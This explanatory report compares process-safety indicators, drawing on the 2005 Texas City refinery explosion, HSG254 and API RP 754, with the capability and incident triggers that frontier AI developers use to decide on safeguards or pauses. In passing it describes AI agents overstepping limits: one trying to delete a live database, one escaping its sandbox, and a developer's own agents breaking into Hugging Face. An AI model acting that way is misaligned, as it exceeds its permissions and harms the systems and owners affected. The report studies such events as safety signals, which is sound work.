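# Leading and Lagging Safety Indicators: From Process Safety to Triggers for AI Safeguards

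## What safety indicators measure and what triggers AI safeguards

A safety indicator is a measurement that an organisation uses to judge how close it is to an accident. Chemical plants, oil rigs and airlines have tracked them for decades. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now need them too, because they must repeatedly decide whether to add safeguards to a model, hold back its release or pause the training of the next one.

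A developer can base that decision on tests of what the model is able to do, run before release, or on evidence of what it has done once in use. Such evidence might be a group of hackers found among its users, or an AI agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) that entered a system without permission. Tests come earlier but may not predict what happens in use, while evidence from use comes only after someone has been exposed to the risk. Developers have based their published thresholds mostly on tests, which has proved harder than they expected.

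### The vocabulary

Safety engineers sort indicators by whether the measurement comes before or after something goes wrong in operation.

| Term | Meaning | In a plant | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging indicator | A count of unwanted events that have already happened in operation, whether or not they did harm | Leaks of flammable liquid in a year | Accounts that a developer removed in a quarter because their owners used its model for hacking |
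| Leading indicator | A measure of a hazard, a safeguard or safety work, taken before a failure in operation | The share of relief valves overdue for inspection | A model's score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused serious harm and did not | A tank overflows, and the vapour disperses before it meets a flame | An agent tries to delete a company's live database, and a permission check stops it |
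| Precursor | An event that lies on the causal path to a catastrophe and happens more often than the catastrophe | A small gas leak from a corroded pipe | An agent gets out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that should contain it |
| Exposure | The amount of use during which an incident could occur | Hours of operation | Sessions or agent-hours |

The agent's failed attempt to delete the database is a lagging indicator, even though it hurt nobody, because it happened while the system was in use. The same attempt in a test before release would be a leading indicator, though the distinction is less clear when a test affects other people's computers, as happened in 2026. An event can also fit more than one term. A small gas leak is a precursor to an explosion, and it is also a near miss if it could have killed someone but didn't. Exposure is the number that counts are divided by to get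 a rate, and doesn't itself measure danger. Forty accounts used for hacking among a million users is a rate a hundred times higher than forty among a hundred million.

An indicator becomes a trigger once a developer has stated in advance that a certain reading obliges it to act.

### If-then commitments

Most triggers in AI policy are if-then commitments, promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one example in detail. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

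His example is the threat of chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make them, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would increase that number. From this threat he derives a "tripwire capability", which company policies usually call a capability threshold. A model crosses it if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He assumes this person went to college and has perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise in the field.

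The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and it must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do this should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

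It is still hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment, which nobody can run, would give novices equipment and the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group. Karnofsky therefore describes several substitutes. Novices might attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. Human experts might play the model's part in a chat, so that researchers learn where advice helps most. The weakest substitutes are quick tests, such as questions about biology, which were the most common kind in 2024.

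Answering the questions in the quick tests is strictly easier than guiding a novice to a weapon, so a model that fails them is far from the tripwire. A model that passes may still be far from the tripwire, or may already have reached it. To allow for error, a developer can build in a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) expected that improving models would eventually pass the easy tests, and proposed "limit evals" for when that happens. These are the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon of concern. If a model passes even a test like this, the developer should arguably assume that it may well have the dangerous capability, though some doubt would remain because success in a controlled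 setting does not prove that the model adds danger outside it.

He also saw a role for incidents in managing other risks. If a model turned out to be very useful for fraud, early cases might lead banks to spend more on detection before the losses grew too large, so he saw less need for a tripwire there. Noticing and reacting may also suit other risks that build up over many small incidents. He reserved tripwires for catastrophes with damages above roughly $10 billion or $100 billion, depending on their likelihood, where the first event could be the one a developer most needed to prevent.

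### What the company policies use as triggers

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the company then promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic has since loosened that promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. One of the delays it promises applies only if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow.

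The "if" side is a table of four items under the heading "capability or usage threshold". Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known agents and one for novel ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and enough autonomy to commit sabotage. This threshold depends partly on usage, because people decide what the system can access. The fourth, on automated research, is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause.

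None of the four is a count of incidents. Anthropic also names the circumstances in which it will publish a risk analysis outside its regular cycle of three to six months, and these concern the arrival of a more capable or more dangerous model, not incidents. Misuse data still has a supporting role. Anthropic lists threat intelligence among its protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and its periodic Risk Reports can include evidence other than tests. It does not specify in advance how many cases of misuse, or how serious a case, would require it to strengthen its protections, though it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

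OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement). A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would suffice. OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each it has chosen in advance a score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviews the results and can ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what users may later get the model to do.

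OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement uses the terms "leading indicator" and "lagging indicator". The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It is lagging in the sense that OpenAI would be observing a result, but that result is faster research, which could occur without any accident or misuse.

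OpenAI has a serious reason for keeping incidents out of its thresholds. It tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and only if the harm is immediate or irremediable. Almost by definition, risks that meet these criteria have no incident record. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information on existing risks, but that new risks may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred. In the main text, the closest thing to an incident trigger is OpenAI's promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, which would presumably include a wave of successful misuse.

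In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements, while calling the older one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. These sources inform a judgement, but the framework states no result that would force one.

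Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". In the 2024 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which Karnofsky compared with the other two, one level was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google would decide case by case which safeguards would follow. It has since revised the framework, so these details apply only to the 2024 version.

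OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 went beyond its written thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two developments as the background to a two-week pause in part of the company's training. The first, a test result, was preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The second, an incident, was a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement does not make clear whether either would have led to the pause on its own.

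The same post contains an if-then rule triggered by an event. When automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule stops only the particular training run or evaluation, not the company's wider plans. It also puts the burden of proof on continuing rather than pausing, and does so more plainly than any of the capability thresholds.

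Later proposals use both kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and devotes one of its three parts to investigating misalignment incidents. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage, as described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the company's proposed shared industry thresholds, however, again rely on measuring the model, using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning,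 according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek press report. Anthropic said it had delayed training new models for six weeks for reasons unrelated to any safety incident.

### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that capability tests often don't give clear answers, which is a reason to look for other indicators as well. In its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it was quite unsure whether they had crossed them. It called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as the example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial with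 novices to find out more. Those results were also ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

This weakness of tests that work by elimination appeared once models stopped failing them. The buffer had caused problems even earlier. In an October 2024 note on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its methods could not confidently predict how far a model was from a threshold. In a note dated 10 February 2026 on the same page, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective than it would like.

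OpenAI was in the same position in August. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which is a weaker claim than saying that Astra has them.

A developer can still act under such doubt, and both companies did. Anthropic, for example, applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. But the doubt makes it harder to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would help convince governments and competitors, but found that its own uncertainty made the case weak.

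### What incident data could add

Incidents provide some of the evidence that tests lack, because someone with a real aim faces real obstacles and the safeguards either hold or fail. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* presents the optimistic argument that small-scale misuse will probably come first and be noticed, and that a company running the model on its own servers can then withdraw it. This seems reasonable for much cybercrime, but it fails if the model's weights are already public or if the first misuse causes large-scale harm.

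Even where small events do come first, a count of them is hard to read. The number of incidents on record is, on average, the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of real incidents that someone notices and records. Suppose users run 10 million sessions in a quarter, 20 in every million involve serious misuse, and the developer detects a tenth of them. It would record 20 of the 200 incidents. If it records 40 in the next quarter, the rate of serious misuse may have doubled, the number of sessions may have doubled, or a better monitor may be catching a fifth of incidents instead of a tenth. A trigger set at 30 recorded incidents would go off in all three cases, and in the last it would penalise the developer for improving its monitoring.

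A count of zero incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, a count of zero is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 divided by the product of exposure and detection rate. For the same 10 million sessions and a detection rate of one in ten, that upper limit is about 3 incidents per million sessions, or 30 undetected incidents in total. The limit depends on the detection rate, which developers seldom know.

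Another difficulty is attribution, which means establishing which model, developer and user contributed to a harm and how much. A hacker can use several companies' models in one operation, and each company sees only its own part. A company's logs may record what help the hacker got, but not what the hacker would have achieved without it. Capability thresholds depend on the difference between what someone can do with a model's help and without it. OpenAI's High level in biology, for example, refers to help beyond what a novice could get from the tools of 2021.

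Incident data is closely tied to actual harm, but it is often late, incomplete and hard to attribute to one model. Better monitoring or reporting rules might fix some of these problems, but they would not help a developer that was counting the wrong events. That is roughly what happened at BP's Texas City refinery, where managers were watching injury rates before the 2005 explosion.

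## Texas City, 2005: injury rates that did not measure explosion risk

BP's largest refinery, in Texas City, Texas, had an injury rate about a third of the industry average in early 2005. On 23 March an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. The most detailed account is *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

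### How the tower overflowed

BP had shut part of a gasoline unit for a month of maintenance and was restarting its raffinate splitter, a 170-foot tower that separates a flammable liquid into lighter and heavier components. During a startup, operators pump liquid into the tower, heat it, and drain the heavier component through a valve at the bottom. The written procedure called for about 6½ feet of liquid in the tower.

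The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so it could not measure anything above about nine feet. The night shift filled the tower past that point. One high-level alarm sounded and stayed on, but an independent backup alarm never went off. The night crew left few notes, and at 9:51 a.m. the day crew resumed pumping with the outlet valve closed. The procedure required the valve to be open, but the operator at the controls believed he had been told not to send heavy liquid to storage. Liquid flowed into the tower for about three hours with almost none leaving.

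| Time | Gauge reading | Level the reading implied | Actual level, as the Board later calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The gauge was calibrated for a liquid of the wrong density, so its reading fell as the tower filled. The operator thought it was normal for the level to fall as the tower heated up. Nobody could check the level by eye because the viewing window had been too dirty to read for several years. Supervisors knew the gauge needed repair but had postponed the work until after the startup because the schedule left too little time.

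Shortly before 1 p.m. the operator got liquid flowing out of the bottom of the tower. This made things worse, because the hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the liquid coming in. The contents of the tower expanded and at 1:14 p.m. spilled over the top into a pipe running down the side. The weight of liquid in the pipe forced open three relief valves, and nearly 52,000 gallons flowed towards a blowdown drum, a vessel for catching such discharges. The drum's 113-foot stack was open to the air. About 7,600 gallons shot out of the top and formed a cloud of flammable vapour, which an idling diesel truck probably ignited. All 15 people killed were contractors who were not essential to the startup. They were working in or near temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the drum.

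### What BP measured

BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its recordable injury rate, the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, leaves deaths out of its version of the rate. BP included them but counted each death the same as an injury, so 15 deaths would have raised the rate by the same amount as 15 recordable ankle sprains.

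Injury rates measure personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other harm to individuals that has little to do with what the plant processes. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases that arise from the processing. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2007) points out in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* that most injuries and deaths come from personal hazards, so injury statistics mostly reflect how well a company manages those hazards.

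Suppose a refinery with 2,600 workers, roughly the number at Texas City that spring, records 26 injuries a year. If the yearly chance of an explosion doubles from 1% to 2%, there will still be no explosion in 98 years out of 100, and the injury count in those years will not reflect the added risk. But a campaign that prevents six injuries from falls would cut the injury rate by almost a quarter within the year.

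BP's managers nevertheless treated the injury rate as a measure of overall safety. In July 2004 the refinery reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. Three major accidents killed three workers there that year. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the staff bonus scheme. According to a BP vice president whom the Board cites, senior executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because the rate had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's head told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

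He later defended the reasoning in testimony that Hopkins quotes, saying that "you don't have good OSHA recordables and poor process safety or vice versa". At Texas City, however, leaks rose by half over two years while the injury rate improved. Careless management could well produce both falls and leaks, so the two rates may still go together at many plants.

OSHA also overlooked explosion risk. After an explosion killed 23 people at a Phillips plant in 1989, it promised to take catastrophic risk into account, but it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors carried out no planned inspections of the most thorough kind at any oil refinery.

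### What BP had already recorded

Texas City also counted its losses of containment, which are unplanned releases of material from vessels and pipes. There were 399 in 2002 and 607 in 2004, a rise of 52%. The Board took these figures from a separate review of BP's refineries and describes the measure as "tracked but not managed" by BP.

Better recording could explain some of the increase, but the refinery's equipment was also spending more time out of service. In August 2004, its process safety manager reported that Texas City accounted for over 90% of the year's process safety losses across BP's refineries. Staff were probably under-reporting incidents too. The site's 2005 business plan listed, among its main risks, that people were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences.

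The blowdown system's eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 were a more specific warning than leaks across the whole refinery, which do not show which piece of equipment is about to fail. Two of the incidents were fires. In the other six, flammable vapour gathered at or near ground level and could have exploded if ignited.

One of them closely resembled the 2005 accident. In February 1994, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty gauge misled the operators. Relief valves opened and a large amount of vapour escaped from the blowdown stack. The crew shut the unit down and sprayed the area with water, and the vapour did not ignite.

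The refinery investigated three of the eight near misses, according to the incident investigation chapter of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report and the slides for the Board's public meeting, *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007). The report gives lower figures elsewhere. A later chapter puts the number investigated "as safety incidents" at two, and the executive summary puts it at none. Even on the highest figure, the refinery left most of the near misses unexamined. Staff had logged five as environmental releases and had not entered the other three in any BP database.

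The control computer's records also showed that the refinery had started up the splitter tower 19 times in the five years before the explosion, and that the liquid rose above the range of the gauge in more than three-quarters of those startups. In nearly half of the startups, it stayed there for over an hour. These were precursors in the strict sense, because the 2005 accident began with an overfilled tower. BP had a program for catching such deviations, but the program had no upper limit for the level in this tower, and nobody had switched on the feature that would have reported breaches to managers.

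In 2004, the year before the explosion, a group of BP's senior process safety engineers, including the manager responsible at Texas City, published an article on the lessons of three incidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000. They wrote that measures such as days away from work do not give a good indication of process safety, and they urged companies to develop separate indicators for major hazards.

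It is hard to know whether acting on better indicators would have prevented the explosion. The blowdown system dated from the 1950s, and neither BP nor Amoco, which owned the refinery until the end of 1998, had connected it to a flare, which burns off escaping vapour safely. Some people at BP already understood the hazard, since its engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare in 2002, but the company chose another option because it was cheaper.

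### What the investigators concluded

The Board blamed the organisation more than the operators. The root causes it listed included weak oversight by BP's directors, budget cuts that damaged process safety, and a workplace that discouraged reporting bad news. It also found that senior executives had measured and rewarded personal safety more than process safety. It recommended that BP's directors ensure that the refineries used both leading and lagging indicators of process safety, and that staff could report incidents without fear of retaliation.

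At the Board's urging, BP had also commissioned an independent panel under James Baker, a former U.S. Secretary of State, to review its five American refineries. The panel, whose figures on leaks the Board had used, reported in January 2007. It found serious process safety problems at all five refineries and concluded that BP had relied too heavily on injury rates, which impaired its perception of the risks.

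The panel's second explanation was that BP's reliance on after-the-fact measures had made it harder to detect that conditions were getting worse. In a passage that Hopkins quotes, the panel called it "ill-advised" to rely exclusively or predominantly on lagging indicators to assess process safety.

### Hopkins's correction

Hopkins argues that the panel had confused two separate distinctions. An indicator can concern personal or process safety, and it can be leading or lagging, which gives four combinations. Texas City had indicators of all four kinds. The one BP relied on was lagging, but it was useless for this purpose because it measured the wrong hazard.

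| | Leading | Lagging |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | 48,000 observations of how people worked, in 2004 | Recordable injury rate, a third of the industry average |
| Process safety | Process safety action items closed, down from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004 | Losses of containment, up from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004 |

The evidence from the refinery supports Hopkins. If the problem with injury rates had been lateness, a leading indicator of personal safety should have helped. BP had one in its programme of observing workers, which it greatly expanded in 2004, but the observers did not typically look at anything related to process safety. Both process safety indicators got worse, including the lagging one.

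The most important indicator the panel wanted BP to adopt was a combined count of fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries, all of which are lagging indicators. Hopkins writes that the panel was "perfectly happy with lag indicators, provided they were the right kind".

An AI developer could repeat BP's mistake even if its count is accurate and up to date. If fewer users get abusive text out of a chatbot, that may be a real improvement, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. Testing for abusive text before release would provide evidence earlier, but that evidence would be no more relevant to this risk. A developer should therefore decide which catastrophe an indicator is meant to warn of before considering how early the warning comes.

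Hopkins thinks that once an indicator concerns the right hazard, what matters is how often the events occur, because a company can follow a rate only if there are enough events to count. He describes a "zoom effect" in which deaths may be frequent enough to measure safety across a whole industry, while a single site can go years without one. The site's managers then have to count precursors, but they should go only as far back along the path to the accident as they need to find enough events. He gives priority to counting safeguard failures in actual use, because each one brings the plant closer to a disaster.

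By this standard, 607 leaks in a year were plenty to establish a trend, but eight blowdown incidents in about ten years were too few, and by the Board's timeline five of those happened before BP took over. The incidents were useful for what an investigation of each one could have revealed about the equipment. A rule requiring action after any single release from the stack could therefore have worked, but a statistically convincing rise in such incidents would have been the wrong trigger.

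Hopkins concludes that the difference between leading and lagging indicators is then "largely irrelevant". That seems right for refineries, where small failures happen often enough to learn from. The conclusion is less convincing for hazards with few or no small failures, the kind for which Karnofsky reserved capability thresholds.

The panel's combined count solves the problem of frequency by adding many kinds of event together, so it depends on how those events are defined. Hopkins reports that the panel's definition of a fire included soot found inside a distillation tower and a short circuit in a 120-volt switch, but not a fire in an office rubbish bin. Excluding the bin fire keeps the count relevant to process safety. But if every event counts equally, a shorted switch weighs as much as an explosion, and the total will mostly reflect minor events. The Board left the choice of indicators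 for the industry to the American Petroleum Institute and the United Steelworkers union, asking them to develop a common standard. The institute responded with API RP 754.

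## The refinery indicator standards: HSG254 and API RP 754

After the Grangemouth incidents, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), worked with the Chemical Industries Association to produce *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), better known by its catalogue number, HSG254. Under HSG254, companies choose indicators for each safeguard separately. The American Petroleum Institute (API) published the first edition of RP 754 in 2010. RP 754 instead sorts events and measurements into tiers, with the most serious events at the top.

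### HSG254: indicators for each safeguard

HSE took its model of accidents from the psychologist James Reason. In his model, a plant's defences are like slices of Swiss cheese, and a major accident happens when their holes line up.

Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in a hundred when needed. All three will fail together about one time in a million. If neglect makes one of them fail one time in ten, the chance of all three failing together rises tenfold to one in 100,000, but an accident may still not happen for years. Failures of the neglected safeguard will show up much sooner. Real safeguards are seldom fully independent, since one budget cut can weaken all of them, which is another reason to monitor each one.

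HSE's approach, "dual assurance", gives each important safeguard a lagging indicator, which shows whether the safeguard achieved its purpose, and at least one leading indicator, which shows whether the work that keeps it effective is going to plan. The guide's worked example is a site that stores liquid chemicals in two groups of 80 tanks and receives most of them by ship. The steps for inspection and maintenance are as follows.

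1. Identify what can go wrong. A hose or valve could wear out and leak.
2. Identify the safeguard against it, which here is the inspection and maintenance programme.
3. Describe success. No hose, coupling, pump, valve, flange, pipe, tank or instrument fails and causes an unexpected leak.
4. Set one lagging indicator, the number of such leaks.
5. Set no more than two leading indicators. HSE chose the share of safety-critical equipment that performs to specification when inspected or tested, and the share of maintenance actions completed on time.
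6. Set a tolerance for each leading indicator, which is the point at which senior managers must hear about it. The management team chooses this point, not the person responsible for the work.

HSE rejected the number of fires started by faulty electrical equipment as an indicator because such fires should be very rare. It also rejected the share of inspections done on schedule, which many plants use, because the condition of the equipment is closer to the outcome that matters.

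The tolerances work much like triggers. If the tolerance is 97% and 12 of the 200 valves the site tests in a quarter fail, only 94% have met the specification, so the result goes to senior managers even if nothing has leaked. Lagging indicators have a stricter rule, because HSE wants an investigation every time a safeguard fails to achieve its purpose.

The two kinds of indicator can also disagree. If the leading indicators look good but leaks are frequent, HSE concludes that the safeguard probably doesn't work. If they look bad but leaks are rare, HSE concludes that the company is probably measuring something too remote from the safeguard.

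The second conclusion is risky when leaks are rare. A site that averages one leak a year has about a 78% chance of having none in a given quarter. If worn valves double the leak rate, the chance is still about 61%. A quarter without leaks is therefore weak evidence that the failed valve tests don't matter, and those failures may be the early warning that HSE wanted.

### Three types of measure, two labels

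Hopkins sorted the indicators in HSG254 into three types:

- **Type A** measures safety work, such as the share of alarm tests done on schedule.
- **Type B** measures failures that the safety work uncovers, such as the share of alarms that fail when tested.
- **Type C** measures failures in use, such as the number of alarms that fail when the plant needs them.

For an AI developer, the equivalents might be the share of planned misuse-filter tests the developer has completed, the share of test attacks that got past the filter, and the number of real users who got past it.

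A plant can do well on type A and badly on type B, or the reverse. It can test every alarm on time and find that many are broken, or fall behind on testing while every alarm works. Type A is also the easiest to manipulate. Hopkins warns that if managers' pay depends on how many audit actions they close, they can close more by doing each one badly. He thinks equipment failure rates are harder to manipulate this way.

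HSE had only two labels for these three types, and Hopkins found that it applied them in three different ways.

| Type of measure | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | HSE's distinction between inputs and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: safety work done | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| B: failures found in testing | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| C: failures in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

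HSE formally defines a leading indicator as one that reveals weaknesses during routine checks, and a lagging indicator as one that reveals them after an incident. Type A fits neither definition because it records only whether the checks took place. Elsewhere, HSE describes leading indicators as inputs and lagging indicators as outcomes, and its lagging examples include alarms that fail "either in use or during testing". A broken alarm found during a test is therefore leading under the formal definition but lagging under HSE's own example.

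Hopkins thinks it is reasonable to call types A and B leading and type C lagging, which is consistent with most of the examples, but he sees little point in insisting on it. The companies he had studied that were actively looking for indicators used all three types and paid little attention to the labels.

Travers (2016), a process safety consultant who helped write HSG254, agrees in *Why a near-miss is never a leading indicator!* that the label matters less than the action a company takes, but he makes an exception for near misses. He argues that every safeguard has an intended result and that a near miss means a safeguard failed to deliver its result, so a near miss is always an outcome. He worries that the term "near miss" makes it easy to dismiss such events as lucky escapes, and would rather call them "adverse system outcomes".

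Travers gives the example of filling a tank. He counts it as a success only if the liquid stays at the planned level, which is below the first alarm. Most people would call it a success if the tank didn't overflow, or perhaps if no alarm sounded. For Travers, any higher level means that the system for controlling the level has failed, even if the alarms and the automatic cut-off would have prevented an overflow. By this standard, most of the splitter tower's recorded startups at Texas City were failures.

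Travers also thinks that companies undervalue lagging indicators. In their search for leading ones, he writes, they end up with obscure measures that have little to do with major accidents. The measure of staff competence he sees most often is the number of people who have attended a training course. He would rather have someone watch workers carry out critical tasks and question them about the hazards. He counts this as a leading indicator too, so he objects only to badly chosen ones.

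The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, takes the opposite view of near misses in its *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), which it coordinates with RP 754. CCPS accepts that a near miss is usually an actual event and so could count as lagging, but reports that many companies use near misses as a substitute for a leading indicator because a rise in them may warn of something worse.

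Both descriptions are accurate, because an overfilled tower is a lagging indicator of failed level control and a leading indicator of a possible explosion. Travers makes the better case about how a company should respond, which is to investigate the failure that has already happened.

### RP 754: four tiers

API's *Recommended Practice 754* sorts indicators into four tiers and relies less on the labels "leading" and "lagging". Tiers 1 and 2 count unplanned releases and their consequences, and API considers them suitable for public reporting. Tiers 3 and 4 are for a company's internal use.

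API (2026) announced a fourth edition of RP 754 on 6 August. It keeps the four tiers, revises the assessment of releases that don't ignite and adjusts the cost thresholds for inflation, but the announcement doesn't give the new amounts. The thresholds below come from the third edition, published in 2021, as API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) sets them out. The examples for Tiers 3 and 4 come from CCPS.

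| Tier | What it covers | Criteria or examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | A worker dies or misses a day of work through injury; a member of the public dies or enters hospital; officials tell a community to evacuate or shelter; a fire or explosion does at least $100,000 of direct damage; or the release exceeds the Tier 1 quantity within an hour |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A worker has a recordable injury; a fire or explosion does at least $2,500 of direct damage; or the release exceeds the lower Tier 2 quantity within an hour |
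| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | The process goes outside its safe limits; a relief valve opens; a pipe fails an inspection; a leak is too small for Tier 2 |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management systems | Results of safety audits, management reviews and observations of people at work |

The threshold quantities depend on how dangerous the material is and whether it escapes outdoors or inside a building.

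| Material | Tier 1, outdoors | Tier 1, indoors | Tier 2, outdoors | Tier 2, indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic class of inhaled materials | 5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.5 kg | 0.25 kg |
| Flammable gas | 500 kg | 50 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg |
| Highly flammable liquid, such as gasoline | 1,000 kg | 100 kg | 100 kg | 50 kg |
| Strong acid | None | None | 1,000 kg | 500 kg |

The indoor limits are lower because vapour builds up in a confined space and people have fewer ways out. A company that spills a tonne of gasoline outdoors within an hour must record a Tier 1 event even if the gasoline never ignites and nobody is hurt. Tier 1, the most serious tier, therefore includes some near misses, so the count depends less on whether there was a spark nearby.

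A discharge from a relief valve counts in Tier 1 or 2 only if it exceeds the threshold quantity and also has one of four consequences, such as liquid raining down or a flammable mixture forming at ground level in a place people can freely enter. The six releases at Texas City in which vapour gathered at or near the ground would probably have met this second condition, and would have counted if they were large enough. The overfilled startups would belong in Tier 3 and the overdue safety actions in Tier 4. RP 754 would have given BP consistent categories for these warnings, though BP would still have had to act on them.

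To compare sites of different sizes, companies turn the counts into rates:

Tier 1 rate = (number of Tier 1 events ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

The multiplier is roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. API chose working hours because the data is easy to obtain, is somewhat relevant to harm and suits many kinds of plant. But hours measure how much people work, which is only loosely related to how much dangerous material the plant handles. A refinery that automates some jobs but has the same number of leaks will report a higher rate.

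The third edition also made companies weight each Tier 1 event by severity, which partly solves the problem of minor events dominating a combined count. On the scale CCPS sets out, an event can score 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories, for a maximum of 135. The death of one worker scores 9 points, and several deaths score 27. Because the scale stops there, an accident that kills two workers gets the same score for harm to people as one that kills two hundred. That may be acceptable for comparing refineries, but a scale for AI catastrophes would need to go much higher.

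Every revision of the standard also makes trends harder to follow. The original committee expected to learn from the first edition and revise it, according to Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2017). In 2021 the third edition removed outdoor releases of strong acids from Tier 1, and CCPS acknowledges that this may reduce the number of reported events without reducing the amount of acid released. The new cost thresholds could have a similar effect. Inflation had brought smaller and smaller fires above the old Tier 1 threshold of $100,000. Raising the threshold corrects for this, but a refinery with the same fires as the year before may now report fewer of them. Companies need to recount earlier years under the new rules before they claim an improvement.

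### How many events make a rate

Hopkins gives no figure for how many events make a usable rate, but simple probability shows how much the number matters.

Suppose exposure and the underlying rate are the same in two years, and the events are independent. Each event is then equally likely to fall in either year. Three events can fall in eight equally likely ways, and in four of those at least two are in the second year. So with three events in total, chance alone produces a doubling from one to two, or a rise from zero to three, half the time.

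| Events in first year | Events in second year | Chance of a split at least this uneven towards the second year, if the rate is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 20 | 5% |
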